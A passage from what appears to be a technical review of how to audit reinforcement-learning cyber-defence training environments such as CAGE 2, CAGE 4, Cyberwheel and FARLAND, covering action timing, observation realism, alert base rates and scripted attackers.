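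The penalty for a dropped Restore is harder to justify. A comment in the code describes it as a flat penalty for the host's downtime, but a Restore that never runs causes no downtime. In another thread, a participant had reported that Restore was the only defender action with a penalty. The maintainers replied that they would correct the documentation but probably not the code, because changing the code would make later scores incomparable with those from the competition. Rice and colleagues recommend rejecting any command sent to a busy agent and returning an error, adding the flag to the observation vector, and penalising only commands that the controller accepts.

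CAGE 2 can't have this problem because all its actions finish within one step, so the problem isn't among the errors that CybORG++ repaired.

### What the dropped commands cost

Rice and colleagues measured the effect on the reference defenders by switching off the busy check in each and leaving the trained policy unchanged. They ran 100 episodes with the check and 100 without it, using the same environment seeds and the stock attacker.

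| Average per episode | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the busy check | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Score without it | −286.90 | −282.41 |
| Cost of ignoring the flag | 99.58 | 145.98 |
| Restores sent to busy agents without the check | 102.58 | 145.98 |

H-MARL Expert executed the same actions at every tick of all 100 episodes whether or not it ignored the flag. The network fared the same, and all 145.98 points lost were penalties for Restores that never ran. KEEP's executed actions did change, because its policy chooses partly at random and the extra choices shifted the random sequence. Its additional Restore penalties came to 103.45 points, enough to account for its entire loss. Against nine other attackers, KEEP lost between 82 and 155 points by ignoring the flag.

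These amounts are large for this benchmark. The two defenders' scores are 50.89 points apart with their checks on and 4.49 points apart with both off. Without its check, H-MARL Expert would score far below KEEP's normal score instead of well above it, even though it would defend the network in exactly the same way.

The experiment does not show how much other entrants lost. Rice and colleagues did not test a defender built on the documented observation vector. Such a defender would have incurred the penalties during training and might have learned to send fewer Restores.

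### Commands from a supervisor

The busy check protects only commands from the defender's own policy. If a human or another program steps in with an order, that order bypasses the check, and the controller drops it if the agent is busy.

Rice and colleagues discovered the problem this way while building a system to measure what a human supervisor adds to a trained defender. In place of the human, they used a script that can see the true state of the network. When the attacker holds a host, the script orders the responsible agent to restore it. The script waits at least 32 ticks between orders to the same agent. They tested it mainly against a harsher attacker of their own, which gains root access faster and concentrates on disruption, because a supervisor can improve little against the stock attacker.

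When the script sent its orders immediately, only 60.5% of them ran on KEEP and 35.8% on H-MARL Expert. Most of the difference arose because the agents were busy 38.5% of the time on KEEP and 52.9% on H-MARL Expert. When the script waited until the agent was idle, about 99% of its orders ran on both. The few exceptions probably came too close to the end of an episode to finish.

Waiting improved the score by 172.7 points per episode on KEEP and 316.3 on H-MARL Expert. The gains were this large partly because orders were dropped without waiting, and partly because the script then stayed silent for 32 ticks after each dropped order, as a human would if they believed it had gone through. A supervisor that noticed the failure and tried again would lose less. Against the stock attacker, the gains were much smaller, at 25.3 and 27.6 points, of which 11.9 and 20.6 came from avoiding the points deducted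 for Restore.

A simple queue would recover most of the loss. Rice and colleagues let the script decide while the agent was busy, and the program held the script's first order until the agent was free. This queue made no detectable difference on KEEP compared with waiting for the agent to be idle before deciding, and it lowered the score on H-MARL Expert by about 30 points, perhaps because some orders were out of date by the time they ran.

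Before Rice and colleagues found that orders were being dropped, their results misled them about the defenders. The supervisor seemed to recover 48.7% of the extra damage done by the harsher attacker when supervising KEEP, but only 14.0% with H-MARL Expert, which suggested that a hierarchical defender was much harder to supervise. Once orders were held until agents were idle, the shares were 67.3% and 58.7%. Decoys had also looked harmful. Under supervision, a hand-written defender that placed decoys scored 243.6 points below a similar one without them, but the gap shrank to 40.7 points when orders were held. Placing decoys had kept the agents busy, so the controller had dropped more of the orders that mattered.

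In the most extreme case, Rice and colleagues ran KEEP against the stock attacker with a version of the script that did not pause between orders. When the script sent orders immediately, it issued about 402 Restores per episode, of which about 74 ran, and scored 333 points below KEEP alone. When it waited for agents to be idle, the executed actions were the same as before in all 100 episodes, but the score rose by 327 points. A researcher who looked only at the first score would conclude that a supervisor with perfect information about the attacker makes a defender far worse.

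An audit of any environment in which actions take time should log commands and executed actions separately. A short test is to start a long action, send a different command before it ends, and then check the network, the error messages and the reward.

### Training with and without the busy check

The busy check also changes how a defender learns. For actions that last several steps, reinforcement learning has a standard treatment: the learner credits an action with all the rewards that arrive while it runs. For a five-tick Restore, this sum is

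r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + γ⁴r₅

and everything after it counts γ⁵ times as much as it would have at the start. KEEP's training program does something else. It skips an agent while it is busy, adds the rewards from that time to the agent's next decision, and discounts once per decision however long the action lasted. If users lose work during a Restore and the agent's next action is Analyse, some of the penalty for the lost work counts against Analyse.

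Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch with and without the check, using four training seeds. For each seed, the two runs began with identical weights and drew the same sequence of networks. Each policy update used five episodes. The table gives the average score against the stock attacker over the four seeds. Both versions had the check switched on for these tests, so dropped Restores did not lower the score of the version trained without it.

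| Updates | Trained with the check | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2210.5 | −997.7 |
| 200 | −718.2 | −863.7 |
| 300 | −538.9 | −703.7 |
| 400 | −457.8 | −707.6 |

At 100 updates, the version without the check was ahead in all four pairs, by 454 to 1,654 points. From 200 updates on, it was behind in all four, by 63 to 460 points. Switching on the check afterwards did not make up for having trained without it.

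With four pairs, the result is suggestive at best. If the check made no difference, all four pairs would still differ in the same direction one time in eight. The comparison also stops at 400 updates, a fifth of the way to the point where KEEP's performance is supposed to level off. Rice and colleagues continued only the runs with the check beyond 400 updates, so we don't know whether the runs without it would have caught up.

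Nor does the experiment reveal why the check matters, because removing it changes several things at once:

- The policy pays for Restores it sends while busy, and may learn from those charges.
- It receives more training examples, 500 per agent in each episode compared with about 350 with the check.
- Each reward counts towards a different decision.
- Later rewards shrink with every tick that passes, where previously they shrank with every decision.

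Any of these could explain the early lead or the later deficit. Rice and colleagues propose a further experiment that would keep the check but credit each reward to the action that produced it and discount it by the tick. This would separate the effect of the check from that of KEEP's bookkeeping.

The two reference defenders handle busy agents differently during training. H-MARL Expert masks the unavailable actions, so the busy tick stays in the training data with Sleep as the only choice. KEEP removes the tick from the data. Hicks and colleagues generally recommend masking invalid actions, because it saves the learner from wasting time on choices that can't work. Most people who train a defender on CAGE 4 will get one of these treatments from their wrapper without realising it.

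### Turns, fixed steps and concurrent events

On a real network, attackers, users and defenders can act at any time, and hundreds of processes run at once on a single machine. Training environments impose an order on these events, and that order affects what a defender can achieve.

In *Less is more?*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) trained defenders on small simulated networks, with either the attacker or the defender moving first in each step. With an extended set of actions, the best average score was −0.9 when the attacker moved first and 0 when the defender did. Moving first let the defender prevent an attack that would otherwise have succeeded at the end of the step.

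Moving first can also be a disadvantage. With a basic set of actions, one of their reward schemes rewarded the defender only when the attacker held no machine. If the attacker moves last, this reward depends on whether the attacker launches an attack in that step, however thoroughly the defender has just cleaned up. The reward can therefore be close to noise when the defender moves first, though it can be a useful signal when the defender moves last.

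Tholl and colleagues acknowledge that their version of CAGE 2 still has an unrealistic feature, the strict alternation of moves. Hicks and colleagues advise against turns unless the real problem has a known order. If an environment keeps turns to make training practical, they recommend testing how sensitive the trained policy is to the order. In CAGE 2, where the defender's Remove can race the attacker's escalation, this test would show whether the defender still copes when it loses races that it always won in training.

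CAGE 4 is more realistic because a slow attack can overlap with a slow response, but every action still starts and ends on a common clock. Hicks and colleagues point out that using a discount factor γ or a fixed episode length usually means assuming that every step represents the same amount of real time. With γ at 0.99, a loss 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Those 100 steps last less than two hours if each step is a minute, but about four days if each step is an hour. If an environment doesn't define the length of a step, readers can't tell how far ahead in real time its defenders have learned to plan.

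Fixed episodes also leave out anything that happens after they end. Some attackers gain access to a network months or years before they use it, and a defender trained on short episodes can't learn that a seemingly harmless foothold matters later. For such threats, Hicks and colleagues suggest training without a fixed horizon.

They would also like environments to vary how long an action takes and how soon its effects become visible, to let actions overlap, and to include events that no agent causes, such as scheduled system processes. R3ACE, a simulator from the Alan Turing Institute, already runs in continuous time, advancing from one event to the next, but its developers have demonstrated it only on a very small problem. In the larger environments in use today, an auditor can at least reverse the order of moves, randomly lengthen or shorten each action, and rerun the trained defender. If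 the defender's score collapses, its policy depends on the simulator's turn order or timing.

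## Checking what the defender can see

Even with realistic actions and timing, a defender can learn bad habits from unrealistic observations. An observation may contain information that no monitoring tool could supply, such as a bit that is 1 whenever the attacker controls a host, and the policy then depends on an input it won't have on a real network. Observations may also leave out information that a human operator would have on screen, such as which process raised an alert and which account ran it. Without that information, the policy never learns distinctions that it could make on a real network.

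Hicks and colleagues call the impossible kind "magic" observations, and report that participants in their workshop complained repeatedly of both faults. Both can arise when designers copy observations straight from the simulator's state, as they often do. That state may include facts that no tool could reliably detect, but in a simple simulator it also holds far less detail than real logs, so the defender can end up knowing less than an operator would.

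### Naming the source of each field

To find magic observations, an auditor can go through the observation field by field and name the log or sensor on the target network that would produce each one. If nobody can name a source, the field is magic. If there is a source, the auditor should ask how often it misses an attack, how often it reports one that didn't happen, and how late its reports arrive. To find missing information, the auditor can list what the operators' tools show and check whether each item is in the observation.

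The table applies the test to five fields from environments in the earlier comparison.

| Field | Possible source on a real network | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Yawning Titan: node is compromised (optional) | None | Magic |
| CAGE 2: exploit detected on this host | Intrusion detection system | Plausible, but too reliable |
| CAGE 4: malicious process on this host | Monitoring software on the host | Plausible, but without the process's name or account |
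| CAGE 4: traffic blocked between two zones | Firewall configuration | Realistic |
| CAGE 4: mission phase | The organisation's own plans | Realistic |

CAGE 2's wrapper reduces everything known about a host to one of five codes. The code for an exploit is the same whichever service the attacker used. According to the Alan Turing Institute, Remove fails when the exploited service runs as root or SYSTEM. On a host with several services, the defender therefore can't tell from the code whether Remove will work. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes CybORG's wrappers as maintaining good realism, but an operator could look up the service in the alert. The loss affects nearly all research on CAGE 2, since Nyberg and Johnson in 2024 knew of no related work that used anything but the wrapped observations.

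CAGE 2's alerts are also unrealistically reliable. Claypoole and colleagues note that the environment assumes attacks are of known types and detection works, and that users don't cause false alarms until CAGE 4. If only an attack can raise an exploit alert, a defender can safely treat every such alert as proof of an attack and has no reason to learn to check it.

CAGE 4's standard observation loses information in other ways. *CAGE 4 submissions*, one competition team's notes, reports that the default wrapper left out the malicious files found by Analyse, so a defender relying on it would spend two ticks on an inspection and never see those findings. The team fixed this by passing the simulator's raw observation to its agents. Hicks and colleagues warn against designs that hide an action's consequences, because they give the learner nothing useful to learn from. The standard vectors also omit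 the flag that shows whether an agent is busy.

CAGE 4 also has no memory for alerts. Rice and colleagues explain that an event appears in the observation only at the step when it occurs. A real security team keeps its alerts in a database, so the defender lacks information that operators would have. Both H-MARL Expert and the winning entry recovered this information by keeping a flag on each host named in an alert until the defender used Restore or Remove on that host.

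### Cyberwheel's simulated detectors

In Cyberwheel, the defender sees attacks only through simulated detectors. Each attack sends the detectors a base alert that lists its source host, target hosts, the services involved and the attack technique. In an example from Oesch and colleagues, malware on host A exploits a service on host B, and the detectors may miss this or wrongly report that host C was exploited. The designers want the defender to read from an organisation's SIEM (security information and event management system, the central store for alerts and logs) and never directly from the hosts. This should make a trained defender easier to connect to the organisation's existing tools.

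Cyberwheel's observations come from models of detection tools. Hicks and colleagues, who cite Cyberwheel as an example of good practice, describe the observations less precisely as coming from existing detection tools. *CyberWorld* (2026), which trains defenders in Cyberwheel, lists detector models as something researchers can configure, so the models' miss rates and false-alert rates are assumptions that should be recorded on the audit sheet.

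The pattern of false alerts matters as well as their number. In the 2024 design, only the attacker's actions create base alerts and there are no simulated users, so false alerts have to come from noise in the detectors. On a real network, many false alerts have regular causes. For example, a detector might mistake a nightly backup for data theft and raise the same alert on the same server every night. A defender could learn to recognise that pattern, but not by training on purely random noise.

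A researcher can also add fields to a well-designed environment that a real defender might not have. In *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026), the defender in Cyberwheel sees four kinds of information about each host: its current alert, a fading record of earlier alerts, whether the host is isolated or has a decoy, and an "inferred attack stage" from 0 (no activity) to 6 (impact). The first three have obvious sources. The attack stage could come from a SIEM rule that combines alerts, or the program could copy it from the attacker's script, which a real defender can't see. An auditor would have to read the code to find out which.

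### FARLAND and attackers who shape the observation

Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), in *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, presented FARLAND, a training environment from the MITRE Corporation and the US National Security Agency. Its designers treat the choice of what each agent can observe, and with what uncertainty, as part of the threat model. Whoever sets up an experiment has to write an observation filter, a function

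m: S → Ω

that takes the state of the network and returns what the agent observes. In their example, the defender sees counts for each host. Some are counts of events that start there, such as file transfers, web requests, SSH (remote login) events and scans. Others are counts of failures that the host reports, such as failed file transfers. Ordinary network monitors and host logs could produce most of these numbers.

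FARLAND also lets the attacker influence what the defender sees. Earlier research on attacking reinforcement learning often assumed that an adversary could edit the learner's observations directly. Molina-Markham and colleagues consider this unrealistic for network defence, because encryption and similar measures can protect logs and traffic data. In FARLAND the attacker has to manipulate observations indirectly, through what it does on the network:

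1. It works out which observation would push the defender's policy in the direction it wants.
2. It estimates which actions on the hosts it controls would be most likely to produce that observation.
3. It carries out those actions, which can look like the work of ordinary users.

In the experiment, an attacker tried to steal sensitive data from a network of ten nodes. The defender could isolate a host or move it to a decoy network, and lost reward for doing either to a host that was behaving normally. Against an ordinary attacker, the defender in the best training run learned to let the attacker steal fake data in the decoy network, and its average reward was close to the maximum of 1. Molina-Markham and colleagues then repeated the training with the same algorithm and settings against an attacker that also took user-like actions. The defender failed to learn a suitable policy, and the attacker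 stole the real data most of the time.

The result comes from one algorithm on one small network, so it shows that such deception can work but not how often. The case against direct tampering is also incomplete, because encryption protects a log entry only after it leaves the host. An intruder with root access can stop the host from writing the entry or make it write a false one. FARLAND's own attacker can replace any program on a machine it controls. An auditor should therefore check whether an intruder on a host could trigger or suppress each field that depends on that host's own reports.

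### Measuring remembered alerts as a detector

An observation field with a plausible source can still be a poor guide to where the attacker is. The true state of the network is available in a simulator, so an auditor can measure how good a guide the field is by treating it as a detector and comparing it with that state.

Rice and colleagues ran this check for CAGE 4, using the same kind of memory as H-MARL Expert. Any observation that named a host raised that host's flag, except for the list of hosts in the first observation and entries that only repeated the agent's own last action. The defender was KEEP, supervised by a script that read these flags instead of the true state. The figures count host-steps (one host at one step) and cover only hosts that the defenders are responsible for.

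| Share | Harsher attacker | Stock attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Host-steps on which the attacker held the host | 20.1% | 20.8% |
| Host-steps flagged | 34.5% | 38.0% |
| Compromised host-steps that were flagged | 48.0% | 52.1% |
| Flagged host-steps that were compromised | 27.9% | 28.5% |

The flags missed about half of the compromised host-steps, and nearly three-quarters of the flags were on clean hosts. Under the harsher attacker, random flags would have been right 20.1% of the time, so the remembered alerts were right only 1.39 times as often as random flags.

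These numbers depend on the simulator's sensors, the rule for remembering alerts and the defender's behaviour. A defender that is slow to clean up leaves old flags standing, and users' false alerts add flags on hosts that the attacker never touched. A memory that faded with time, like the one in the Cyberwheel experiment, would presumably flag fewer clean hosts but drop the flags for some quiet intruders. An auditor should therefore measure the observation as the policy receives it, including any memory that the defender's code adds. Some papers report the precision of the defender's Restores, which is a different quantity from the precision of the flags.

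### How the base rate changes what an alert means

The last row of the table follows from the other three by Bayes' rule. Write C for "the host is compromised" and F for "the host is flagged". Then

P(C | F) = P(C) × P(F | C) / P(F)

With the figures for the harsher attacker, this is

0.201 × 0.480 / 0.345 ≈ 0.28

so about 28% of flags are right. P(C), the share of host-steps that are compromised, is the base rate.

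Now suppose that the same detector works on a network where only one host in 1,000 is compromised. The calculation needs the false-flag rate, which is the share of clean host-steps that are flagged. Flags on compromised hosts make up 0.201 × 0.480 ≈ 0.096 of all host-steps, so flags on clean hosts make up 0.345 − 0.096 ≈ 0.249. Clean host-steps are 0.799 of the total, and 0.249 / 0.799 ≈ 0.31. With a base rate of 0.001, the result becomes

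0.001 × 0.48 / (0.001 × 0.48 + 0.999 × 0.31) ≈ 0.0015

Only about 0.15% of flags are now correct, although the detector itself has not changed. The next table shows how this percentage changes at base rates in between.

| Hosts compromised | Hosts flagged | Flags that are right | Clean hosts flagged for each compromised host flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.1% | 34.5% | 28% | 2.6 |
| 5% | 31.9% | 7.5% | 12 |
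| 1% | 31.3% | 1.5% | 64 |
| 0.1% | 31.1% | 0.15% | 647 |

The number of flags hardly changes between the top and bottom rows, so a defender that looked only at this number would have little sign that nearly all the flags had become false.

However, the best response depends on the base rate. Suppose that a Restore subtracts one point from the score and prevents a loss of B points if the host is compromised, but achieves nothing if the host is clean. Restoring a flagged host then raises the expected score if B is greater than 1 / P(C | F). That threshold is about 3.6 points at CAGE 4's base rate and about 650 points at a base rate of one in 1,000. A policy that learned to restore flagged hosts in CAGE 4 could be right to do so there and still spend nearly all its time rebuilding healthy machines on the network with the lower base rate.

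Even a rate of one compromised host in 1,000 means that an organisation with 1,000 machines has an intruder on one of them at every moment of the year. CAGE 4's rate is about one in five because its design puts an attacker at work in every episode, with a permanent foothold from which to return. The rate also depends on how quickly the defenders clean up. The designers never had to choose this number, but a defender trained in the environment learns to act as if it were true. How often hosts are compromised is therefore a hidden assumption and needs its own row on the audit sheet.

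The example holds the false-flag rate at 31% while the attacker becomes rarer, which is a weakness. Some flags on clean hosts in CAGE 4 may come from the attacker's scans and failed exploits, and these would become rarer too. But to keep 28% of flags correct at a base rate of one in 1,000, the false-flag rate would have to fall to about 0.12%, roughly 1/250 of its measured value. False alerts from ordinary users would not fall just because there were fewer attacks.

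Measurements on an emulated network suggest that a rate this low is hard to reach even with real monitoring software. *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate*, a dataset of attacks and defences on such a network, used the security monitor Wazuh and a program that translated its alerts into attack steps, each of which is one thing an attacker might have achieved. The researchers recorded several two-hour periods with no attacker or defender present, so every attack step reported was false. In each time step, each possible attack step had on average a 1.7% chance of being falsely reported without simulated users and a 3.3% chance with them. At 3.3%, if one in 1,000 possible attack steps had really occurred, only about 3% of the reported steps would be real, even if the detector never missed one.

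The difference between 1.7% and 3.3% also shows why an environment without users makes alerts look more trustworthy than they are. Rice and colleagues describe the alerts that reach a working network's security operations centre, the team that monitors the network, as mostly noise. The proportion will differ between organisations, so an auditor should use the target network's own records to find how many alerts arrive each day, how many of them investigators confirm, and how long a compromised machine usually stays compromised. With these figures, the auditor can replace the simulator's base rate and false-flag rate with realistic ones and repeat the calculation.

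### Starting simple and adding noise in stages

Designers have good reason to keep observations simple, because otherwise the defender may not learn at all. A single workstation's disk can hold a terabyte of data, and no learning algorithm can take in the full state of a network. Molina-Markham and colleagues accept that a defender may have to use only part of the information available to it. Hicks and colleagues add that irrelevant fields, especially ones that vary a lot, can make learning harder and give an attacker more inputs to manipulate.

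This argument strongly supports leaving things out, but it gives weaker support to perfect sensors and none to magic fields. It also doesn't require the final training environment to be as simple as the first. Hicks and colleagues advise starting small and gradually adding detail to observations as well as actions, until the noise and delay in the defender's information match what operators face.

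Several environments support this approach. FARLAND's designers built it so that researchers could gradually make the network and its users more complex, and planned to automate the increase whenever the defender performed well enough. Oesch and colleagues listed "turning up the difficulty" as future work for Cyberwheel. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) presents an environment with noisy, partial observations, named difficulty presets and a separate set of conditions for evaluation. Staged training was only planned for FARLAND and Cyberwheel, so their papers don't show that a defender trained this way copes better with noise than one that faced it from the start. Researchers can test that by giving both defenders the same amount of training and comparing them on an emulated network, where some teams have already tried defenders trained with false alerts.

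The stages should change how reliable a field is but not what it means. For example, a field can stand for "the intrusion detector has reported an exploit on this host" throughout training. At first the detector catches every attack and raises no false alerts. Later it misses some attacks, then it reports innocent activity, and finally its reports arrive late. The policy can then adjust how much it relies on the field without learning a new input.

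The base rate of attacks needs similar treatment. A defender that almost never met an attacker would have little chance to learn how to respond, so frequent attacks make sense early in training. Later episodes should include long periods when users trigger false alerts but no attacker is present. CAGE 2's idle attacker is not a substitute, because without false alerts the defender has no reason to restore a healthy machine.

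Magic fields should be absent from the start of training. If a policy learns to read compromise directly from one bit, it does not need to learn to infer compromise from alerts, and removing the bit later would force it to relearn the main part of its task.

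## Checking the scripted attackers and simulated users

The attackers and simulated users in a training environment are usually short programs with fixed rules, so a defender can earn part of its score by anticipating habits that no real intruder or employee has. An auditor should write out the rules, list what they omit, and test how changing them affects the defender's score.

### B-line and Meander in CAGE 2

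B-line starts with knowledge of the network and goes straight to the operational server. Meander has to explore, and it tries to gain root access on every host in one subnet before moving to the next. Kiely and colleagues added Sleep, an idle attacker, to test whether a defender can recognise that there is no threat.

Meander also keeps a list of hosts it has exploited. According to *Beyond CAGE*, it never exploits a listed host again unless its latest attempt failed, even if the defender has since removed Meander from that host. One successful Restore can therefore protect a host from Meander for the rest of the episode, whereas a real intruder could come back through the same unpatched flaw.

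Neither script learns from what the defender does. Both repeat exploits that have failed, and Claypoole and colleagues found that 40% to 45% of attempts to gain root access targeted hosts where the attacker already had it. Each of these wasted moves gives the defender a step to act while the attacker makes no progress.

Many of the best CAGE 2 entries exploited the small number of attack scripts. They trained one policy against B-line and another against Meander, then added a selector to identify the attacking script and hand control to the matching policy. Variations on this design took first, third, fourth and fifth place. On a real network, the selector would have to match an unknown intruder to one of these two scripts.

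An experiment in *Beyond CAGE* suggests that the scripts are predictable. A team at Apple trained a defender that received no false alerts, missed no attacks and knew which script it faced. Its total score was −54.73, barely better than the −57.14 of the team's best ordinary entry. Over 100 steps against B-line, it did worse than that entry, scoring −14.94 compared with −11.5. The team's explanation is that B-line follows a fixed path, so a defender that has learned the path relies less on good alerts.

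### CAGE 4's stock attacker

The stock attacker in CAGE 4 keeps a list of the hosts it knows and records how far it has got with each. Whenever it is free to act, it picks a host from the list at random, then picks an action with probabilities that depend only on how far it has got with that host. The table shows the probabilities given in CAGE Challenge's code reference. "Search" means looking for other hosts on the same subnet.

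| What the attacker has on the host | Subnet not yet searched | Subnet already searched |
|---|---|---|
| Its address | Search 50%, fast scan 25%, quiet scan 25% | Fast scan 50%, quiet scan 50% |
| A list of its services | Search 25%, check for decoys 25%, exploit 50% | Check for decoys 25%, exploit 75% |
| User access | Search 50%, gain root access 50% | Gain root access 100% |
| Root access | Search 50%, disrupt 25%, degrade 25% | Disrupt 50%, degrade 50% |

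Suppose the attacker knows which services a server runs but has not searched the server's subnet. When it picks this server, three things can happen:

- It searches the subnet (25%). This takes one tick and moves every host it knows there into the right-hand column.
- It checks the server for decoys (25%). This takes two ticks, misses half of all decoys and leaves the server's record as it was.
- It tries an exploit (50%), which takes four ticks. If the exploit works, the attacker gains user access. If not, the record stays the same, and the chance of another exploit next time is again 50%, however many have failed.

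Let x be the average number of times the attacker has to pick this server before it tries an exploit, counting the pick that leads to the attempt. Once it has searched the subnet, each pick leads to an exploit with probability 0.75, so it needs 4/3 picks on average. Therefore

x = 1 + 0.25x + 0.25 × 4/3

which gives x = 16/9, or about 1.8. An attacker that knows ten hosts picks this one only a tenth of the time, so it makes up to 18 choices on average before its first attempt. Choosing hosts at random makes the attacker slow, and it also means that an attacker with root access on a valuable server often wanders off to do something else.

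CAGE Challenge's *Red Overview* describes two main ways attackers spread between zones. Root access on the first server in a zone reveals the addresses of the first servers in connected zones, and simulated users sometimes let an attacker in by opening a phishing email. Each zone has at most one attacker, which can hold several hosts.

Two parts of the documentation could mislead an auditor. According to TTCP's README, each attacker uses a randomly selected strategy, but scoring uses only the stock attacker, whose probabilities never change. The *Red Overview* template for new attackers uses a state missing from its own list and has no rows for hosts whose services the attacker knows, so the stock attacker's table is a better starting point for a variant.

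### What the scripts leave out

The table also makes it easy to see what the stock attacker never does:

- It does not prefer valuable targets. A workstation is as likely a choice as a server. The software has an option that gives servers a 75% chance, but it is off by default.
- It does not decide to be stealthy. Fast scans have a 75% chance of raising an alert and quiet ones 25%, and the attacker uses both equally often, so half of its scans raise an alert.
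- It never leaves a host voluntarily. An action for this exists, but its probability is zero.
- It does not lie low. It acts whenever it is free, so a defender never meets an intruder who waits for weeks.
- It does not adapt. It notices when it has lost access to a host and updates its list, but the probabilities stay the same whatever the defender does.

The attackers' goal is also fixed. CAGE 2's attackers try to disrupt one server, and CAGE 4's try to disrupt or degrade services. None of the actions listed for CAGE 4 steals data, so a defender has no reason to learn that a quiet intruder on a file server may already have done the worst damage.

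The attacker's foothold is permanent in both challenges, so a defender can never end an incident. Human responders try to evict the intruder, confirm that the network is clean and return to normal work, but a defender trained here never reaches the last two stages. A permanent foothold may be realistic for an organisation that depends on a supplier it can't inspect. For most others, the auditor should add episodes in which eviction is possible and check whether the defender stops intervening after evicting the attacker.

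### Simulated users

Users don't affect the score in CAGE 2, because its reward formula has no term for lost work. The sources disagree about whether users cause false alerts. *Beyond CAGE* describes a simulated user whose activity causes them, while Claypoole and colleagues write that users cause none before CAGE 4. An auditor could settle this by running CAGE 2 with the idle attacker and a defender that only monitors, because any alert would then be false.

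In CAGE 4, every host has a user. At each tick the user works locally, contacts a service or rests. TTCP sets the chance that an action causes a false alert at 1%. The seven defended zones have between 28 and 112 hosts in total. With 70 hosts, an episode would contain about 350 false alerts if every user were active at all 500 ticks. The real number is lower because users sometimes rest.

Users can also let an attacker in by opening a phishing email or contacting a compromised service. CAGE Challenge's *2 Agents* explains that phishing happens inside the "local work" action and does not appear in the list of actions. The action log may therefore show an intruder on a previously clean host without showing an attack. The defender can't prevent phishing because it has no command to filter email or warn users.

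A CAGE 4 defender loses points when a user's work fails, whoever caused the failure. The attacker can cause it by degrading a host. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) points out that the defender can also cause it by blocking traffic that a user needs or restoring the machine the user is working on. The defender therefore has a reason to weigh the damage from an intrusion against the disruption from its own response.

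CAGE 2 applies the same penalty for a Restore whether the machine is idle or in the middle of a production run. A defender can therefore learn to use fewer Restores, but it can't learn to wait for a quiet moment or to choose a milder command when somebody is using the machine. Nothing in its observations or reward indicates whether a machine is in use.

CAGE 4's users are still much simpler than real ones. They have no working hours or deadlines, so a Restore is equally disruptive at any time of day. When a machine comes back after five ticks, its user resumes work. Real employees might have lost unsaved files, and some would start using a personal laptop that nobody monitors. A defender trained with CAGE 4's users can learn that interrupting users does harm, but it will tend to underestimate harm that outlasts the interruption.

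### Unfamiliar attackers and networks in CAGE 2

The simplest way to test whether a defender depends on a script is to change the script. The Apple team did this in 2022 with its six CAGE 2 entries, which had placed between second and fourteenth. The team wrote RandomMeander, a version of Meander that may attack any host it has discovered, including hosts it already controls and hosts from which the defender has removed it. The table shows average scores over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each.

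| Defender | Meander | RandomMeander |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −972.43 | −794.00 |
| Acts at random | −566.41 | −428.16 |
| Simple rule that uses Restore | −192.62 | −175.22 |
| Second-placed entry | −19.45 | −26.83 |
| Tenth-placed entry | −22.82 | −37.54 |
| Fourteenth-placed entry | −57.89 | −42.08 |

The first three defenders did better against RandomMeander, which wastes turns attacking hosts it already controls. Five of the six trained defenders did worse, by 11% to 65%, or only about 3 to 15 points. The sixth, which had the worst score against Meander, improved. The team suspects that the other five did worse partly because RandomMeander returns to hosts it has lost, which they had never seen an attacker do.

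The team also changed the network, swapping the identities of four user machines in one test and two enterprise servers in another. The new networks were about as hard to defend as the old one, since the do-nothing defender and the simple rule scored within a few per cent of their earlier results. But the second-placed entry fell from −57.14 to −166.2 and −172.3. Each bit of its observation refers to a particular host, so it had learned facts about individual machines, including which decoys work on which server. In a third test, which only added routes for the attacker, it scored −71.2. The team considers this last kind of mismatch the most likely in practice, because organisations usually know what their machines are but not every path between them.

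An attacker that learns can do more damage than a modified script. *The Art of Digital Deception* (Meijer, 2024), a master's project at the University of Edinburgh, trained an attacker against a fixed defender in CybORG. The defender did well against the original scripts but was more than 40% less able to protect the operational server against the trained attacker.

### Changing the probabilities in CAGE 4

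In CAGE 4, an auditor can create a new attacker by editing the table of probabilities. A stealthy variant, for example, could use only quiet scans, which would cut the share that raise an alert from 50% to 25% but make each scan take three ticks. With only fast scans, 75% would raise an alert and each would take one tick. The CAGE 4 organisers also used stealthy and aggressive variants in 2025.

The harsher attacker that Rice and colleagues used in their supervision experiments is another edited version. They altered six of the eight sets of probabilities. An attacker with user access on a host in an unsearched subnet now tries for root access 90% of the time instead of 50%. Once it has root access there, it searches only 5% of the time and otherwise disrupts or degrades services. They also made the attacker favour hosts it already controls, by putting 64% of the weight in its choice of host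 on those where it has root access.

KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65, and H-MARL Expert's from −136.43 to −842.76. Both defenders lost about six times as many points as before.

Intermediate versions show which change worsened KEEP's score. The table gives KEEP's average score as the attacker puts more weight on hosts where it has root access.

| Attacker | KEEP's score |
|---|---|
| Stock attacker | −187.32 |
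| New action probabilities, host chosen at random | −316.62 |
| The same, with 4% of the weight on hosts with root access | −325.11 |
| 16% | −539.17 |
| 32% | −773.08 |
| 48% | −928.16 |
| 64% | −1,115.65 |

The new action probabilities alone added 129 points to the loss. The other 799 came only when the attacker also preferred to return to hosts it controlled. The stock attacker's random choice of host therefore protects the defender from a lot of damage. Rice and colleagues do not give a score for the preference alone, so the two effects may depend on each other.

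### Trident's results

*TRIDENT* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, August 2026) reports the largest losses. When four CAGE 4 defenders faced attackers that could adapt to them, the defenders' performance fell by 628% on average. A loss of that size would take a defender that normally scored −150 down to about −1,092. In Cyberwheel, the attackers eliminated more than 99% of the defender's reward.

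These two percentages can't be compared. A CAGE 4 score is a sum of penalties, so it can grow to many times its original size. The Cyberwheel figure measures how much of a reward disappeared, and at 100% all of it is gone. Even within CAGE 4, percentages depend on the starting score. Under Rice and colleagues' harsher attacker, H-MARL Expert's loss grew by 518% and KEEP's by 496%, although KEEP lost 222 more points than H-MARL Expert. Averaging the percentages therefore gives more weight to defenders that started with better scores.

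Rice and colleagues' attacker was a hand-edited table that did no learning, yet it increased two defenders' losses by about 500%. An attacker therefore doesn't need to adapt to cause large losses. Comparing the two sets of results doesn't measure how much adaptation contributed, because they come from different sets of defenders.

### Brittle defender or harsher attacker?

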